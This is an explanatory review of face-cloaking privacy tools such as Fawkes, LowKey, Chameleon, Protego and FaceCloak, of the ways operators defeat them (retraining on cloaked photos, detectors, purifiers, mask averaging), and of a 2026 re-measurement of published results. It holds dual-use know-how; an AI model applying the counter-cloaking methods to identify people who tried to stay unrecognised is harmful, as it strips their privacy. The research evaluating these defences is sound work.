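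To test whether later models resist old perturbations, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues first looked at ordinary image classifiers, because researchers have published so many of them over the years. They computed perturbations against four models from 2015, with a budget of 16, and tried the altered images on 14 others. A model from December 2015 classified 8% of them correctly, down from 76% for unaltered images, and a model from October 2020 classified 57% correctly, down from 83%. The paper calls the old perturbations "near-ineffective" against later models, which overstates the result, since the newest model's accuracy still fell by 26 points. Progress was also uneven, with one 2019 model classifying 26% correctly when a 2018 model had reached 49%. Old perturbations tend to weaken, but nobody can predict how long a particular one will last.

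When people instead change how they look to the camera, for instance by wearing patterned glasses, the operator has to choose a model first and the user can adapt to it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore left that case out of their argument.

### An operator who only switches to another model

For faces, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used FaceScrub, the celebrity photo collection from LowKey's own tests. They treated one person in the collection as the user, altered all of that person's gallery photos with a tool at its strongest setting, and left everyone else's photos clean. The operator gave each new, unaltered photo the name attached to the closest embedding in the gallery. The researchers repeated this with 20 different people as the user and averaged the error rate, the share of the user's new photos that got the wrong name.

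The 2021 test covered the original Fawkes (version 0.3, July 2020), its major update (version 1.0, April 2021) and LowKey (January 2021). In the table, "fooled" means the tool raised the error rate substantially.

| Operator's model | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| Celeb1M | not fooled | fooled (100% error) | fooled |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | not fooled | fooled | fooled |
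| MagFace | not fooled | not fooled | fooled |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | not fooled | not fooled | not fooled (16% error) |
| WebFace, retrained on altered photos | not fooled | not fooled | not fooled |

The original Fawkes fooled only WebFace, one of the surrogate models it used to compute its cloaks. It failed even against models that predated it. Version 1.0 used Celeb1M as a surrogate and gave complete protection against it, and this protection transferred to other established models. However, it failed against MagFace, which had come out in March 2021, a month before version 1.0.

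LowKey held up better. It fooled every standard face model in the test, including MagFace, and failed only against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues adapted to recognise faces. They knew of no face recognition system built on CLIP. Ordinary further training on faces made CLIP accurate but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. They restored that resistance by blending the retrained model's weights with the original ones. The blended model correctly identified 92% of photos of unprotected people and 84% of photos of LowKey users.

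These results are weaker evidence than the paper suggests that an operator can defeat the tools by waiting for newer models. CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey, and MagFace appeared before Fawkes 1.0, so neither tool was defeated by a model released years later. The perturbations failed on models that differed enough from the surrogate models used to create them. Future models will presumably differ too, which is a good reason to expect the same failure, but LowKey would still have fooled an operator who bought the newest specialised face recogniser in the spring of 2021.

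MagFace named 96.6% of clean photos correctly and the blended CLIP only 92%, so an operator might not want to give up accuracy for the sake of a few cloaked users. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore ran MagFace first and used a more resistant model only when MagFace found no close match. Fewer than 2% of clean photos needed the second model. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and also recognised most cloaked users. It works because the cloaks tend to move a user's stored photos away from everybody's real embeddings, so a new photo of the user has no close match.

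### What happened on Microsoft's service

In January 2021, two students of security and network engineering repeated part of the original Fawkes study on Microsoft's face service. In *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, Janssen and Carton (2021) took 101 photos of one of themselves, cloaked 70 with Fawkes 0.3.1 and uploaded these 70 along with photos of 40 other people. The service still identified all 31 uncloaked photos at every cloaking level they tried, although its average confidence fell from 96.6% without cloaks to 79.3% at the highest level.

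In 2020, Shan and colleagues had reported that the same Microsoft service recognised none of 32 photos. Each test involved only one person, and Janssen and Carton added other people to the gallery, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference in results. According to BGR, in early 2021 the Fawkes developers reported evidence that Microsoft had trained its service against their cloaks, and they patched the program. Microsoft may instead have changed its model without targeting Fawkes, since version 0.3 of the program failed against nearly every model the Stanford group tested.

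A software update only helps with photos that the user has yet to post. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues measured this by altering half of a user's photos with Fawkes 0.3 and the other half with version 1.0. When version 1.0 had altered all the photos, the error rate against Celeb1M was 100%. With the mixed set it was 6%, because the photos altered with version 0.3 were enough to identify the user.

### An operator who trains on altered photos

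An operator who does not want to wait can use the public tool to train a model against it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used Fawkes and LowKey to alter copies of the photos of 265 celebrities, about half of those in the FaceScrub collection. They then trained the WebFace model further on both the clean and the altered photos, labelled with the correct names, so that it learned to give the two versions similar embeddings. They tested it on users whose photos had not been used in this training.

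Before the extra training, the model's error rate was 55% to 77% for users of the three tools, compared with 8% for people without protection. Afterwards, it was no higher for users than for anyone else. The retrained model did equally well on a second collection, of 150 celebrities, that was not used in the extra training. Retraining also worked for operators who train a classifier on each person's photos, the case Fawkes was designed for.

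The experiment weakens Zhao's reply to Clearview that training on cloaked photos would corrupt the company's model. The operator makes its own cloaked photos from pictures of people whose names it knows, and what the model learns from them also applies to cloaked photos of strangers. Training this way is also easier than making a model resist perturbations in general, because the perturbation is already fixed.

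Altered photos were also easy to detect. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small image classifier on clean and altered photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. It classified 99.8% of photos correctly for both LowKey and the strongest setting of Fawkes, and 99.1% for Fawkes's weakest setting. A detector trained only on Fawkes recognised LowKey's photos almost as well, but one trained only on LowKey missed more than half of the Fawkes photos. An operator could use a detector to discard the altered photos and keep any clean ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also worried that police might single out people who use such tools.

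The detector would be less reliable for that last use than it was in the test, because half the test photos were altered. If only one photo in a thousand on the web were altered, a detector that wrongly flags 0.2% of clean photos would raise about two false alarms for every altered photo it found. These false alarms would hardly matter to an operator who only wants to discard altered photos.

### Removing the perturbation, or copying it

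Purification cleans the photos without changing the recogniser. *FaceGuard* (2020), an early example, describes a network that estimates the perturbation in a face image and subtracts it, keeping the correction small so that the face itself does not change.

Wen (2024), in *PuFace*, built a purifier specifically for cloaked photos, a network trained on pairs of natural photos and copies altered with Fawkes to turn each altered copy back into something close to the natural photo. The operator runs every photo it has collected through the network, so it does not need to know which are cloaked. To make the training pairs, the operator needs a copy of Fawkes, which is public, but not the user's clean photos or any knowledge of the user.

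Wen tested PuFace with two recognisers and three ways of using each, with 20 people in turn as the protected user. On average, the share of the user's new photos that the system misidentified fell from 69.8% to 7.6%, though it was still about 24% in the worst cases for the operator. Accuracy for everybody else stayed between 97% and 99.8%. PuFace also worked against LowKey, although its training included no LowKey photos. Four older purifiers, made for adversarial images in general, usually helped only a little, which suggests that much of PuFace's advantage came from knowledge of the tool. Wen chose recognisers that Fawkes and LowKey use as surrogates, because newer ones often recognised cloaked users without purification.

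*Oriole* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) copies the cloaks instead of removing them. The operator has some clean photos of the user and knows fully how Fawkes chooses its targets. The operator makes many differently cloaked copies of these photos and trains a model on them under the user's name. When a camera later takes a new photo of the user, the operator cloaks that photo too, and its embedding falls in one of the regions the model has learned to associate with the user. The second account that Shan and colleagues recommended gives no protection here, because it only misleads a model about uncloaked faces.

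With Fawkes alone, the four models recognised 11% to 21% of the user's photos. With Oriole they recognised 71% to 88%, still short of the 96% to 98% they reached when nobody used Fawkes. This result depends on the generous assumption that the operator had 50 clean photos of the user. Shan and colleagues' own measurements showed that a much smaller share of clean photos already defeats Fawkes, so this operator would hardly need Oriole. When the operator had only five clean photos, recognition with Oriole fell to a third or less.

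With more recent purifiers, the operator doesn't need to know anything about the protection tool. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and an operator can use a ready-made one to remove a perturbation along with the noise. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes such models as robust purification tools. Zhang and colleagues report that designers of protection tools have responded by moving the perturbation into frequencies that survive processing, or by replacing it with visible changes such as make-up. Make-up is harder to remove as noise, but the operator can still switch to another recogniser.

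### The old tools in a 2026 test

Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *AuraMask*, tested Fawkes and LowKey again while developing protective filters that look like Instagram effects. They compared each altered photo with its own original and counted how often a recogniser still judged them to show the same person. These are the percentages of matches:

| Tool | ArcFace | VGGFace2 | FaceNet |
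|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4 | 99.7 | 51.9 |
| LowKey | 97.4 | 97.0 | 47.0 |

A protected photo is hardest to defend when it is compared with its own original, because pose, light and expression are identical. But LowKey computes its perturbation to separate a photo from its original, so a 97% match rate on ArcFace is a poor result. LowKey gave more protection than Fawkes on pairs of different photos of the same person. All three recognisers date from 2015 to 2018, so the test does not measure how well the tools work against the models of 2026.

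Lagogiannis and colleagues also found that their own filters have a weakness like the one Oriole exploits. Protection fell when both photos being compared had the same filter, so an operator could weaken it by applying that filter to its own photo of the user before searching. Protection held up better when the filters differed, and the group suggests giving users many to choose from.

### The case for imperfect protection

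Fawkes' developers had not promised permanent protection in every situation. In 2020, Emily Wenger told the University of Chicago's computer science department that the team did not expect to solve all privacy violations. "It's about giving individuals agency," she said. The team expected companies to adapt and hoped to make recognition without consent harder and more expensive. Zhao predicted short-term countermeasures but thought tools like Fawkes would matter in the long run.

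The experiments give little support to the argument that defeating the protection takes operators too much time and computing power. Wen did the PuFace work on a personal computer with one graphics card, and at the speed she reports, making the 10,000 altered training photos would take a little over two days. An operator has to do this only once for all its targets, whereas users have to process every photo they post.

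A better argument for these tools is that they delay identification. Lagogiannis and colleagues accept that the tools cannot guarantee protection, but they object to judging them as if users had the same resources as governments and companies. They describe an activist who posts under a pseudonym. If the activist's photos are altered, an automated search starting from a street camera is less likely to find the account, and an analyst who wants to get around the protection has to spend time on it. The activist may need only a few months of protection, but users cannot tell when it has ended because the operator's model is secret.

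Some operators never adapt to cloaks. In the WebFace test, one with an old free recogniser would have misidentified protected users in more than half of the new photos. But users cannot choose who collects their photos, and an operator who has never heard of Fawkes may still install a better model for other reasons.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also argued that the tools can do harm, because people who would otherwise have kept their photos offline may post them, believing they are safe. Their experiments on models could not test this prediction about people's behaviour. The risk still makes honest warnings important, and Lagogiannis and colleagues support such tools only if the risks are adequately communicated.

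### Leaving it to the law

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued that even a perturbation that fooled every future model would come too late for most people. An operator can restrict its gallery to photos posted before the first cloaking tools appeared and match new pictures against those. In their tests, a single clean photo among altered ones weakened protection considerably. This does not apply to someone with no clean photos online, such as a teenager opening a first account, but an operator can still keep that person's altered photos until a newer model can recognise them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people's only hope was legislation to restrict face recognition.

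Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. That ban does not cover emotion recognition in other places, such as shops.

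Wenger thought regulation might help in the long run but expected companies to look for loopholes. "Tools like Fawkes fill that gap," she said, as UChicago CS reported in 2021. A regulator can order a known company to delete the clean photos it already holds, which no perturbation can do. But the tools' failure does not prove that laws will work, and any regulator would find it hard to trace a stalker who uses free software.

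## One reusable mask for each person: Chameleon, Protego and FaceCloak

Fawkes and LowKey compute a separate perturbation for every photo, which takes many passes through a face network. Zhong and Deng (2022), in *OPOM*, timed three per-photo methods, which took 1.65 to 3.5 seconds a photo on a graphics card and 7 to 41 seconds on an ordinary processor. LowKey took 2.35 seconds on the graphics card, so a minute of video at 25 frames a second would take almost an hour. Anyone who relies on a server, as LowKey's users do, also has to send it each new photo unprotected.

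In OPOM, short for "one person one mask", the user computes one universal perturbation, called a mask, from a few photos of themselves. They then add it to every photo they post, which takes almost no computing. A single mask for the whole population would be even more convenient, but it protects less. In one of Zhong and Deng's tests, a mask computed from everybody's photos protected 53% of photos, while personal masks protected 78%.

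### How one mask covers many photos

The mask has to work on photos that the user has not taken yet. Pose, light and expression vary, so the embeddings of one person's photos form a loose cloud. A mask that only pushes each photo away from its own original may move it to another part of the same cloud, where it still matches. OPOM therefore pushes every photo away from a whole region H, which contains all the weighted averages of the embeddings of the user's photos (their convex hull). The mask Δ solves

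maximise Σ_i D(f(x_i + Δ), H), subject to |Δ| ≤ ε

Here f is the surrogate model and D is the distance from a masked photo's embedding to the nearest point of H. The program takes 16 steps along the sign of the gradient, recomputes the nearest point at each step, and keeps the mask within a budget of 8.

Zhong and Deng made a mask for each of 500 ordinary people from up to ten photos and tested it on five other photos of that person. They searched for each masked photo in a gallery of one clean photo of the same person and 10,000 photos of others, as an operator would to identify a new photo. With a surrogate trained by the ArcFace method, the closest match was a stranger in 63% to 87% of searches, depending on the operator's network. Adding momentum and randomly switching off parts of the surrogate at each step raised this to between 72% and 91%. For celebrities, the same version reached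 only 54% to 76%. The masks tended to fail on photos unlike the ones used to compute them, such as those with turned heads, different lighting or partly covered faces.

In Zhong and Deng's comparison, reusable personal masks protected fewer photos than perturbations made for each photo, including LowKey's. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCloak*, trained a network to produce personal masks directly, which cut the time to make one from OPOM's 2.81 seconds to 0.05 seconds. Their masks averaged 75% to 82% protection on ordinary people's photos.

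Both groups also tested their masks on commercial services. Zhong and Deng's masks lowered the average similarity scores from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++, and AdvCloak's masks cut Microsoft's average from 0.81 to 0.33. OPOM did much worse in a later test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). In *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, they compared OPOM, Fawkes and a make-up method on Amazon and Face++, and OPOM gave the least protection. Most scores for the three methods stayed above the services' thresholds for a match. They blamed updates to the services, but they had also compared each altered photo with its own original, which makes a match more likely, and they were arguing for a rival method that gives the face a new identity. Still, light JPEG compression and added noise also weakened OPOM's masks, even on photos chosen because the masks had worked well on them.

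### Chameleon: less visible change and a better choice of surrogates

Chow, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition*, describe a system called Chameleon. It takes a few of the user's photos at a time and adjusts the mask M to minimise

−(average angle between F(x) and F(x − M)) + λ · max((1 − SSIM)/2 − ω, 0)

The first term makes the angle between the clean and masked photos' embeddings as large as possible, averaged over several surrogates F. Chameleon subtracts its mask where OPOM adds one, which makes no practical difference. The second term works like the one in Fawkes and is based on structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. With ω at 0.03, this term stays at zero until SSIM falls below 0.94. Each pixel can also change by at most about 16. Like LowKey, Chameleon includes a real system's cropping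 and resizing in the calculation. OPOM leaves these steps out, and Chow and colleagues found that cropping and resizing could cut its protection by 33%.

How well a mask protects depends heavily on the choice of surrogates. Chameleon picks the two of eight networks whose mistakes in recognising faces differ most. Masks made with that pair protected 91% to 97% of the time, on average, against the other six networks. Masks made with the most similar pair protected only 11% of the time against one network outside the pair. All eight were ArcFace networks, so transfer between them was easier than it would be to an unknown commercial system. Chow and colleagues also reported good protection against two other kinds of recogniser, FaceNet and MagFace, using three surrogates together.

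Chow and colleagues tested Chameleon by masking all the stored photos of ten celebrities, 100 to 145 for each, and searching with clean photos. They used a strict criterion, counting a search as protected only if it ranked a stranger above all of the celebrity's photos, including 22 to 32 not used to compute the mask. But they computed each mask from 78 to 113 photos, far more than the "few" they describe, and did not report how well Chameleon works with ten photos.

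### Protego: masked photos that do not match each other

A mask that pushes all of a person's photos in the same direction leaves them close together, so they can still be matched with each other. Zhong and Deng had already found that an OPOM mask that protected 78% of new photos against a clean gallery protected only 20% when the stored photo carried the same mask. An operator can easily end up with such a gallery by copying masked photos from the web, and may then search it with another masked photo, such as a profile picture. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) examines an operator who adds each newly recognised photo to the gallery, which makes later matches more likely.

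Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*, designed their mask to drive the user's photos apart from one another as well as from the clean ones. The program takes a batch of masked photos and puts the similarity of every pair into a table G. The determinant of G measures the volume that the embeddings span, so it is near zero when they all point the same way and largest when they are at right angles. The part of the objective that provides protection is

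minimise −log det G + (average similarity between masked and clean photos)

For a person with N stored photos, Wang and colleagues retrieved the N closest matches to a search photo and counted the share that showed the right person. Without protection, the share was 71.7%. It fell to about 1% or less when only the stored photos or only the search photo was masked, and to 18.1% when both were. With the first term left out, the share when both were masked was 78.5%, so the mask made the user easier to find than no mask at all.

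The recogniser in that main test was fairly weak, and several of the nine surrogates had the same training data. MagFace, which was not a surrogate, found 98% of unprotected photos and still found 34% of those protected by Protego when both sides were masked. That is a large improvement, but finding a third of a person's stored photos is enough to identify them.

Protego's other change deals with head pose. Earlier masks are designed for a face looking at the camera, and on a turned head the pattern can look like a second, ghostly face. Protego stores its mask as a flat map of the face's surface, where each point matches a fixed spot on the face, such as the tip of the nose. For each new photo, a ready-made network estimates which point of the map each pixel shows, and the program bends the mask to fit. This also lets the mask follow the face from frame to frame in a video. The change mainly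 improves the mask's appearance, and it lowered the share of photos found only slightly, from 20.5% to 18.1%.

### FaceCloak: a mask from a single photo

Many people who want a mask do not have dozens of suitable photos, or do not want to send them to a server. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FaceCloak, which needs only one photo. FaceCloak computes the photo's ArcFace embedding, and a model called Arc2Face uses this embedding to generate eight synthetic portraits of the user with different expressions, poses, lighting, clothes and backgrounds. FaceCloak then computes the mask δ on these portraits instead of real photos.

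The program looks through a gallery for the face most like the user's, G⁺, and the face least like it, G⁻. It then looks for the mask that minimises

(1/n) Σ_i [ ‖φ(S_i + δ) − φ(G⁻)‖ − ‖φ(S_i + δ) − φ(G⁺)‖ ]

where φ is the surrogate and S_i are the n synthetic portraits. This draws the masked portraits towards the distant face and away from the similar one. In the paper's formulas both faces come from the gallery that the operator searches, which a real user cannot see, so in practice the user would have to pick them from some public collection. The program takes ten steps along the sign of the gradient.

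Three additions concentrate the mask where it is most useful. The first draws boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth and lets the pixels inside change by up to 32, compared with the general limit of 8. The second applies the same higher limit to areas of fine detail, such as hair, where changes are harder to see. The third learns a weight for every pixel while the mask is being made, so that pixels with more effect on the embedding receive more of the mask. Without these additions, the masks protected 76.6% of ordinary people's photos. The boxes raised that to 85.8%, and the other two additions together added only one more percentage point.

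Most of FaceCloak's advantage over older masks therefore comes from quadrupling the perturbation budget on the most important parts of the face. Yahn and colleagues say their budget of 8 allows a fair comparison with earlier work, but OPOM kept to 8 everywhere, including those parts.

With an ArcFace surrogate, FaceCloak protected 85.4% of ordinary people's photos, averaged over six networks, and 80.9% of celebrities' photos. The best AdvCloak masks reached 79.8% and 66.4% respectively. Yahn and colleagues took their figures for rival methods from earlier papers. Their figure of 74.2% for OPOM on ordinary people matches Zhong and Deng's result, which used a different surrogate. They left out OPOM's stronger version, which uses momentum and averages 83.5% on ordinary people and 67.5% on celebrities in Zhong and Deng's results. Much of FaceCloak's remaining lead on ordinary people comes from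 one network, labelled IR50, where it reached 96.9%. The earlier papers tested an Inception-ResNet, which may be a different network. On the other five networks, FaceCloak averaged 83.2% and the stronger OPOM averaged 85.7%.

FaceCloak still led by about ten points on celebrities, even though its test was harder, with all of the person's other photos in the gallery rather than just one. It also used only one photo, while OPOM used up to ten. The synthetic portraits seem to be good substitutes for real ones. Masks made from eight real photos did slightly better on the surrogate itself, but real and synthetic photos gave the same protection when Yahn and colleagues tested the masks on five other networks. In a separate test, going from two portraits to eight raised average protection from 68.8% to 75.0%, and using more than eight made little difference.

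These tests compared a masked new photo with a gallery of unmasked ones. Yahn and colleagues present FaceCloak as a defence against companies that collect photos from the web, but then the masked photos would be in the gallery, and the defence would fail if any one of them matched. They tested neither an unmasked nor a masked new photo against a masked gallery. FaceCloak draws all of a user's photos towards the same distant face, so the masked photos may well match each other, as OPOM's do.

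The table compares the practical demands of the four systems.

| | OPOM | Chameleon | Protego | FaceCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos used to make a mask | up to 10 | 78 to 113 | 67 to 81 for four sample users | 1 |
| Time to protect a new photo | one addition | 0.0076 s | 0.093 s on a fast graphics card | one addition, not timed |
| SSIM of protected photos | 0.88 | 0.95 | similar to Chameleon | 0.81 |
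| Commercial services tested by its developers | Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Face++ | none | none | none |

Chow and colleagues measured the SSIM figures for OPOM and Chameleon on an example photo. FaceCloak's figure comes from a version that computes a new mask for each photo with a general budget of 12, so its reusable masks may be less visible. Chow and colleagues also measured 105 seconds a photo for Fawkes and another per-photo method, about 14,000 times as long as Chameleon takes. They did not test commercial services because they expected intruders to use free recognisers, now that Microsoft approves customers by hand. That leaves out companies such as Clearview, which have their own recognisers.

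### Can an operator work out the mask and remove it?

An operator who had a user's Chameleon mask could undo the protection, and Chameleon offers this as a feature. A user who trusts a website can give it the mask as a key, and the site adds the mask back to each photo before recognition. Chow and colleagues tried this for two celebrities. The networks recognised them in 7% and 4% of searches when the photos were protected, and in 100% once the protection was reversed. Applying the wrong person's mask did not help.

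The easiest way to get the mask is to find the same photo with and without it. Subtracting one from the other leaves the mask, apart from some damage from compression. The operator could find both versions if a user protects an old picture that a friend has already posted. A leak from the trusted website would have the same effect. The operator could then remove the mask from all the user's other photos, whereas with Fawkes or LowKey one such pair reveals the perturbation on only one photo.

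An operator who has only masked photos could try averaging. Suppose the operator lines up N of the user's photos, smooths each one and keeps what the smoothing removed. That remainder r_i contains part of the mask, Δ′, which is the same every time, and leftover detail n_i, which changes from photo to photo:

(1/N) Σ_i r_i = Δ′ + (1/N) Σ_i n_i

If the leftovers are independent, their average over N photos shrinks by a factor of the square root of N. If the mask is 8 brightness steps and the leftovers typically vary by 20, they hide the mask in one photo, but their average over 100 photos varies by only about 2. Chameleon's test users had at least 100 masked photos in the gallery.

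The mask would be harder to estimate from real photos. The edges of the eyes and mouth fall in nearly the same place in every aligned photo, so the average would keep some of the user's own features along with the mask. Smoothing also misses any part of the mask that is itself smooth. With Protego, the operator would first have to flatten each face onto the common map, but could use the same network Protego does. These obstacles make the estimate less accurate but do not rule it out.

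None of the developers tested averaging. Chow and colleagues wrote that an operator could not reproduce a user's mask without the same clean photos and random settings. That is reasonable if the operator reruns Chameleon, but it doesn't address an operator who estimates the mask from photos the user has posted. They also tested JPEG compression and two kinds of smoothing, which had little effect. Wang and colleagues added resizing for Protego, and the share of photos found hardly changed. Yahn and colleagues tried noise, blur, compression, and changes in brightness and contrast, with results that varied by network. All these treatments process each photo separately and make no use of the repeated mask. Nobody has measured how accurate an estimate of the mask must be for its removal to restore recognition.

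Wang and colleagues accepted that retraining a recogniser on protected photos might weaken Protego, but thought retraining impractical because somebody would have to label the photos by hand. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had already shown with Fawkes and LowKey that a recogniser's operator can avoid hand labelling by running the public tool on photos of people whose names the operator knows. The code for Chameleon, Protego and FaceCloak is also public, and their developers did not test them against this kind of retraining.

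A user could rotate between several masks, which would leave the operator fewer photos of each to average. Zhong and Deng computed sets of masks that also push photos with different masks away from each other. With five masks, protection was 83% against a gallery of photos carrying a different mask, compared with 20% when all the photos carried the same mask. But each mask was weaker, and protection against a clean gallery fell from 78% to 66% with five masks and 55% with ten. If a user learns that an operator has one of their masks, they can stop using it, but the operator can still clean every photo that already carries it.

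## The 2026 re-measurement of published face protection

The success rate measured for a protected photo depends on how researchers prepare the photo for the recogniser and where they set the threshold for a match. In November 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues at Sabancı University in Istanbul examined both choices in the tests of thirteen face-protection methods published between 2021 and 2026. They found that most of the tests gave the recogniser a picture that no working system would produce and used match thresholds that did not suit the recogniser. They then rescored existing protected photos under realistic conditions. A standard perturbation lost more than half of its protection, while one of the thirteen methods did much better than in the usual test.

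### Perturbations disguised as makeup or photo editing

Several of the thirteen methods visibly alter the face in a way that people may mistake for makeup or a beauty filter. This lets them change the pixels far more than a budget of 8 or 16 would allow.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, presented AMT-GAN, which uses a generator network to copy the makeup in a reference photo onto the user's face. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the generator's output from real photos, and the generator has to match the reference's lip, eye shadow and skin colours. It also has to move the new face's embedding towards that of a chosen stranger on several surrogate models. Makeup-transfer networks are normally also trained so that restoring the original style returns the original photo. The perturbation interfered with this by confusing the generator, so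 Hu and colleagues added a network that removes the perturbation before the original style is restored. They found that AMT-GAN worked better on pictures of women, who dominate the makeup photos it was trained on.

*CLIP2Protect* (Shamshad, 2023) takes makeup instructions as text. It first finds the internal code from which a face generator can reproduce the user's photo. It then searches for a code that fits a description such as "purple lipstick" and also misleads the surrogate models.

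Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) found words too imprecise and went back to reference photos in *DiffAM*. A diffusion model first removes the makeup from the reference photo. CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, turns the versions with and without makeup into embeddings, and the difference between them is a direction that represents that makeup. A second diffusion model learns to change the user's photo in the same direction while moving its face embedding towards the target's.

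*DiffPrivate* (Le and Carlsson, 2025) offers two modes. One adjusts the internal codes of the image generator Stable Diffusion so that the face looks much the same but its embedding shifts. The other edits facial features directly. Users can set the strength of either, but a strong edit can stop friends as well as software from recognising the face. *StyleAT* (2026) describes a study in which 181 people each viewed 30 pairs of photos and judged whether each pair showed the same person. Their accuracy fell steadily as the edits from DiffPrivate and a similar method grew stronger.

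Hu et al. and Sun et al. measured impersonation, so their success rates do not show how often the altered photos still matched the user. The published rates on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, average 30% for MI-FGSM, 45% for AMT-GAN, 62% for CLIP2Protect and 76% for DiffAM across four recognisers.

### How the tests prepare the photos

A working system finds, aligns and crops the face before recognition. Parlayıcı and colleagues checked thirteen methods for these steps. They read the evaluation code for ten of them. The other three had no released evaluation code, so the researchers relied on the code that makes the perturbations or on the paper. Only TIP-IM, a method from 2021, aligned the face. Seven methods shrank the whole photo to the network's input size. Four, including Protego, cropped a box around the face without aligning it, and the steps used for the last were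 undocumented. LowKey had already included alignment in 2021, but later researchers mostly dropped it.

The CLIP2Protect code computes the score on the cropped face but saves the uncropped photo, so a user would post a different picture from the one that was scored.

These differences also make published numbers hard to compare. Sun and colleagues reported that AMT-GAN fooled the recogniser IRSE50 77.0% of the time on CelebA-HQ. A 2025 paper gave 53.3% for the same method, recogniser and photo collection, with the same stated thresholds. The two papers' figures for AMT-GAN differ by 15 percentage points on average over four recognisers, and neither paper explains why. Zhang and colleagues also complained in their survey that differing models, datasets and preprocessing make robustness claims hard to compare.

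### Scoring the same photos again

Parlayıcı and colleagues protected 1,000 portraits from FFHQ, a public collection of faces, and scored the same protected files twice. For the first test they shrank the whole photo, as most of the thirteen methods do. For the second they found five facial points in the protected photo, then aligned and cropped it. They computed each perturbation on three of four common recognisers (IR152, IRSE50, MobileFace and FaceNet) and tested it on the fourth. They counted protection as successful when the photo no longer matched its own clean original. For each way of preparing photos, they set the match threshold to give 1% false accepts.

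MI-FGSM, with a budget of 16, protected 54.8% of photos in the whole-photo test and 24.4% after alignment. A newer method, which allocates more of its budget to the parts of the image where changes matter more, protected 92.9% and 86.0%. A second face detector gave almost the same results. On CelebA-HQ, protection fell after alignment from 72.3% to 34.3% for MI-FGSM and from 97.8% to 89.3% for the newer method.

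The four recognisers date from 2016 to 2019. The losses were larger on three newer recognisers, none of which served as a surrogate. The table gives the percentage of the same FFHQ photos that stayed protected.

| Recogniser | MI-FGSM, whole photo | MI-FGSM, aligned | Budget-allocating, whole photo | Budget-allocating, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.1 | 0.6 | 69.0 | 25.8 |
| MobileFaceNet | 58.9 | 5.9 | 91.3 | 73.1 |
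| ResNet-100 | 32.6 | 0.7 | 66.2 | 20.5 |

After alignment, MI-FGSM gave almost no protection against two of the three recognisers. The budget-allocating method, which appeared to give nearly complete protection in the original test, failed to protect most photos against the same two. To check that their alignment program had not caused the losses, Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller set, using the detector, alignment and recogniser from a widely used software library. Protection from MI-FGSM still fell by 38 to 55 points.

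How much protection MI-FGSM loses on the older recognisers is less certain. When the researchers computed the main set of perturbations, they gave one surrogate, FaceNet, pixel values on the wrong scale. In a corrected set, the share of protection lost fell from 56% to 36%. On the recent recognisers, the corrected set still lost 71% to 93% of its protection.

TIP-IM moved in the opposite direction, protecting 17.8% of whole photos and 42.9% of aligned ones. Parlayıcı and colleagues had predicted before the test that it would do worse on whole photos, because it computes its perturbations on an aligned face and pastes them back into the photo. In a comparison of four methods, it came last by 42 points on whole photos but fell within the range of the other three on aligned ones. The usual test can therefore rank methods in the wrong order as well as exaggerate their protection.

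### Why resizing matters more than cropping

To test how much of the loss came from cropping, which removes the part of the perturbation outside the face, Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps of a working system one at a time, using 300 photos. Changing how the software resampled the picture, which means computing its pixels afresh at a new size, caused by far the largest loss for both methods, 26.6 points for MI-FGSM and 9.5 for the budget-allocating method. Cropping caused losses of 4.7 and 0.4 points. Rotating the face to an upright position made little difference. Errors in locating the facial points slightly helped the user, because the perturbation moved the detector's estimates by about 2.6 pixels and the face ended up misaligned. The effect of each step could have been different if the steps had been added in another order.

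The FFHQ photos in the test are 256 pixels wide, and most recognisers take inputs 112 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole photo to that width takes one sample about every 2.3 pixels. The aligned crop is only about 199 pixels wide, so shrinking it takes one sample about every 1.8 pixels, which makes the face 1.28 times larger in the input.

A perturbation made of fine detail and computed through one kind of resizing can depend on exactly where that method samples the image, and fail when the sampling points move. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between slightly too bright and slightly too dark. A program that reads every second pixel may pick up only the bright ones, but if it starts one pixel later, it picks up only the dark ones and the pattern has the opposite effect.

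Parlayıcı and colleagues shifted the sampling points by half an output pixel, or about 1.14 pixels of the photo, and left the size and crop unchanged. Nobody would notice such a shift in a picture. The shift cut MI-FGSM's protection from 66.0% to 10.5% on IR152, from 47.5% to 3.0% on IRSE50 and from 57.5% to 5.5% on MobileFace. The budget-allocating method lost at most 3.5 points on any recogniser.

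On FaceNet, MI-FGSM lost only 11 points to the shift. FaceNet's input images are 160 pixels wide, so even in the original test it sampled each photo at different points from the three surrogates. When the researchers made FaceNet use the surrogates' sampling points, the loss from alignment grew from 9.5 to 28.5 points. Some of the apparent transfer between networks in the usual test therefore results only from resizing every photo the same way.

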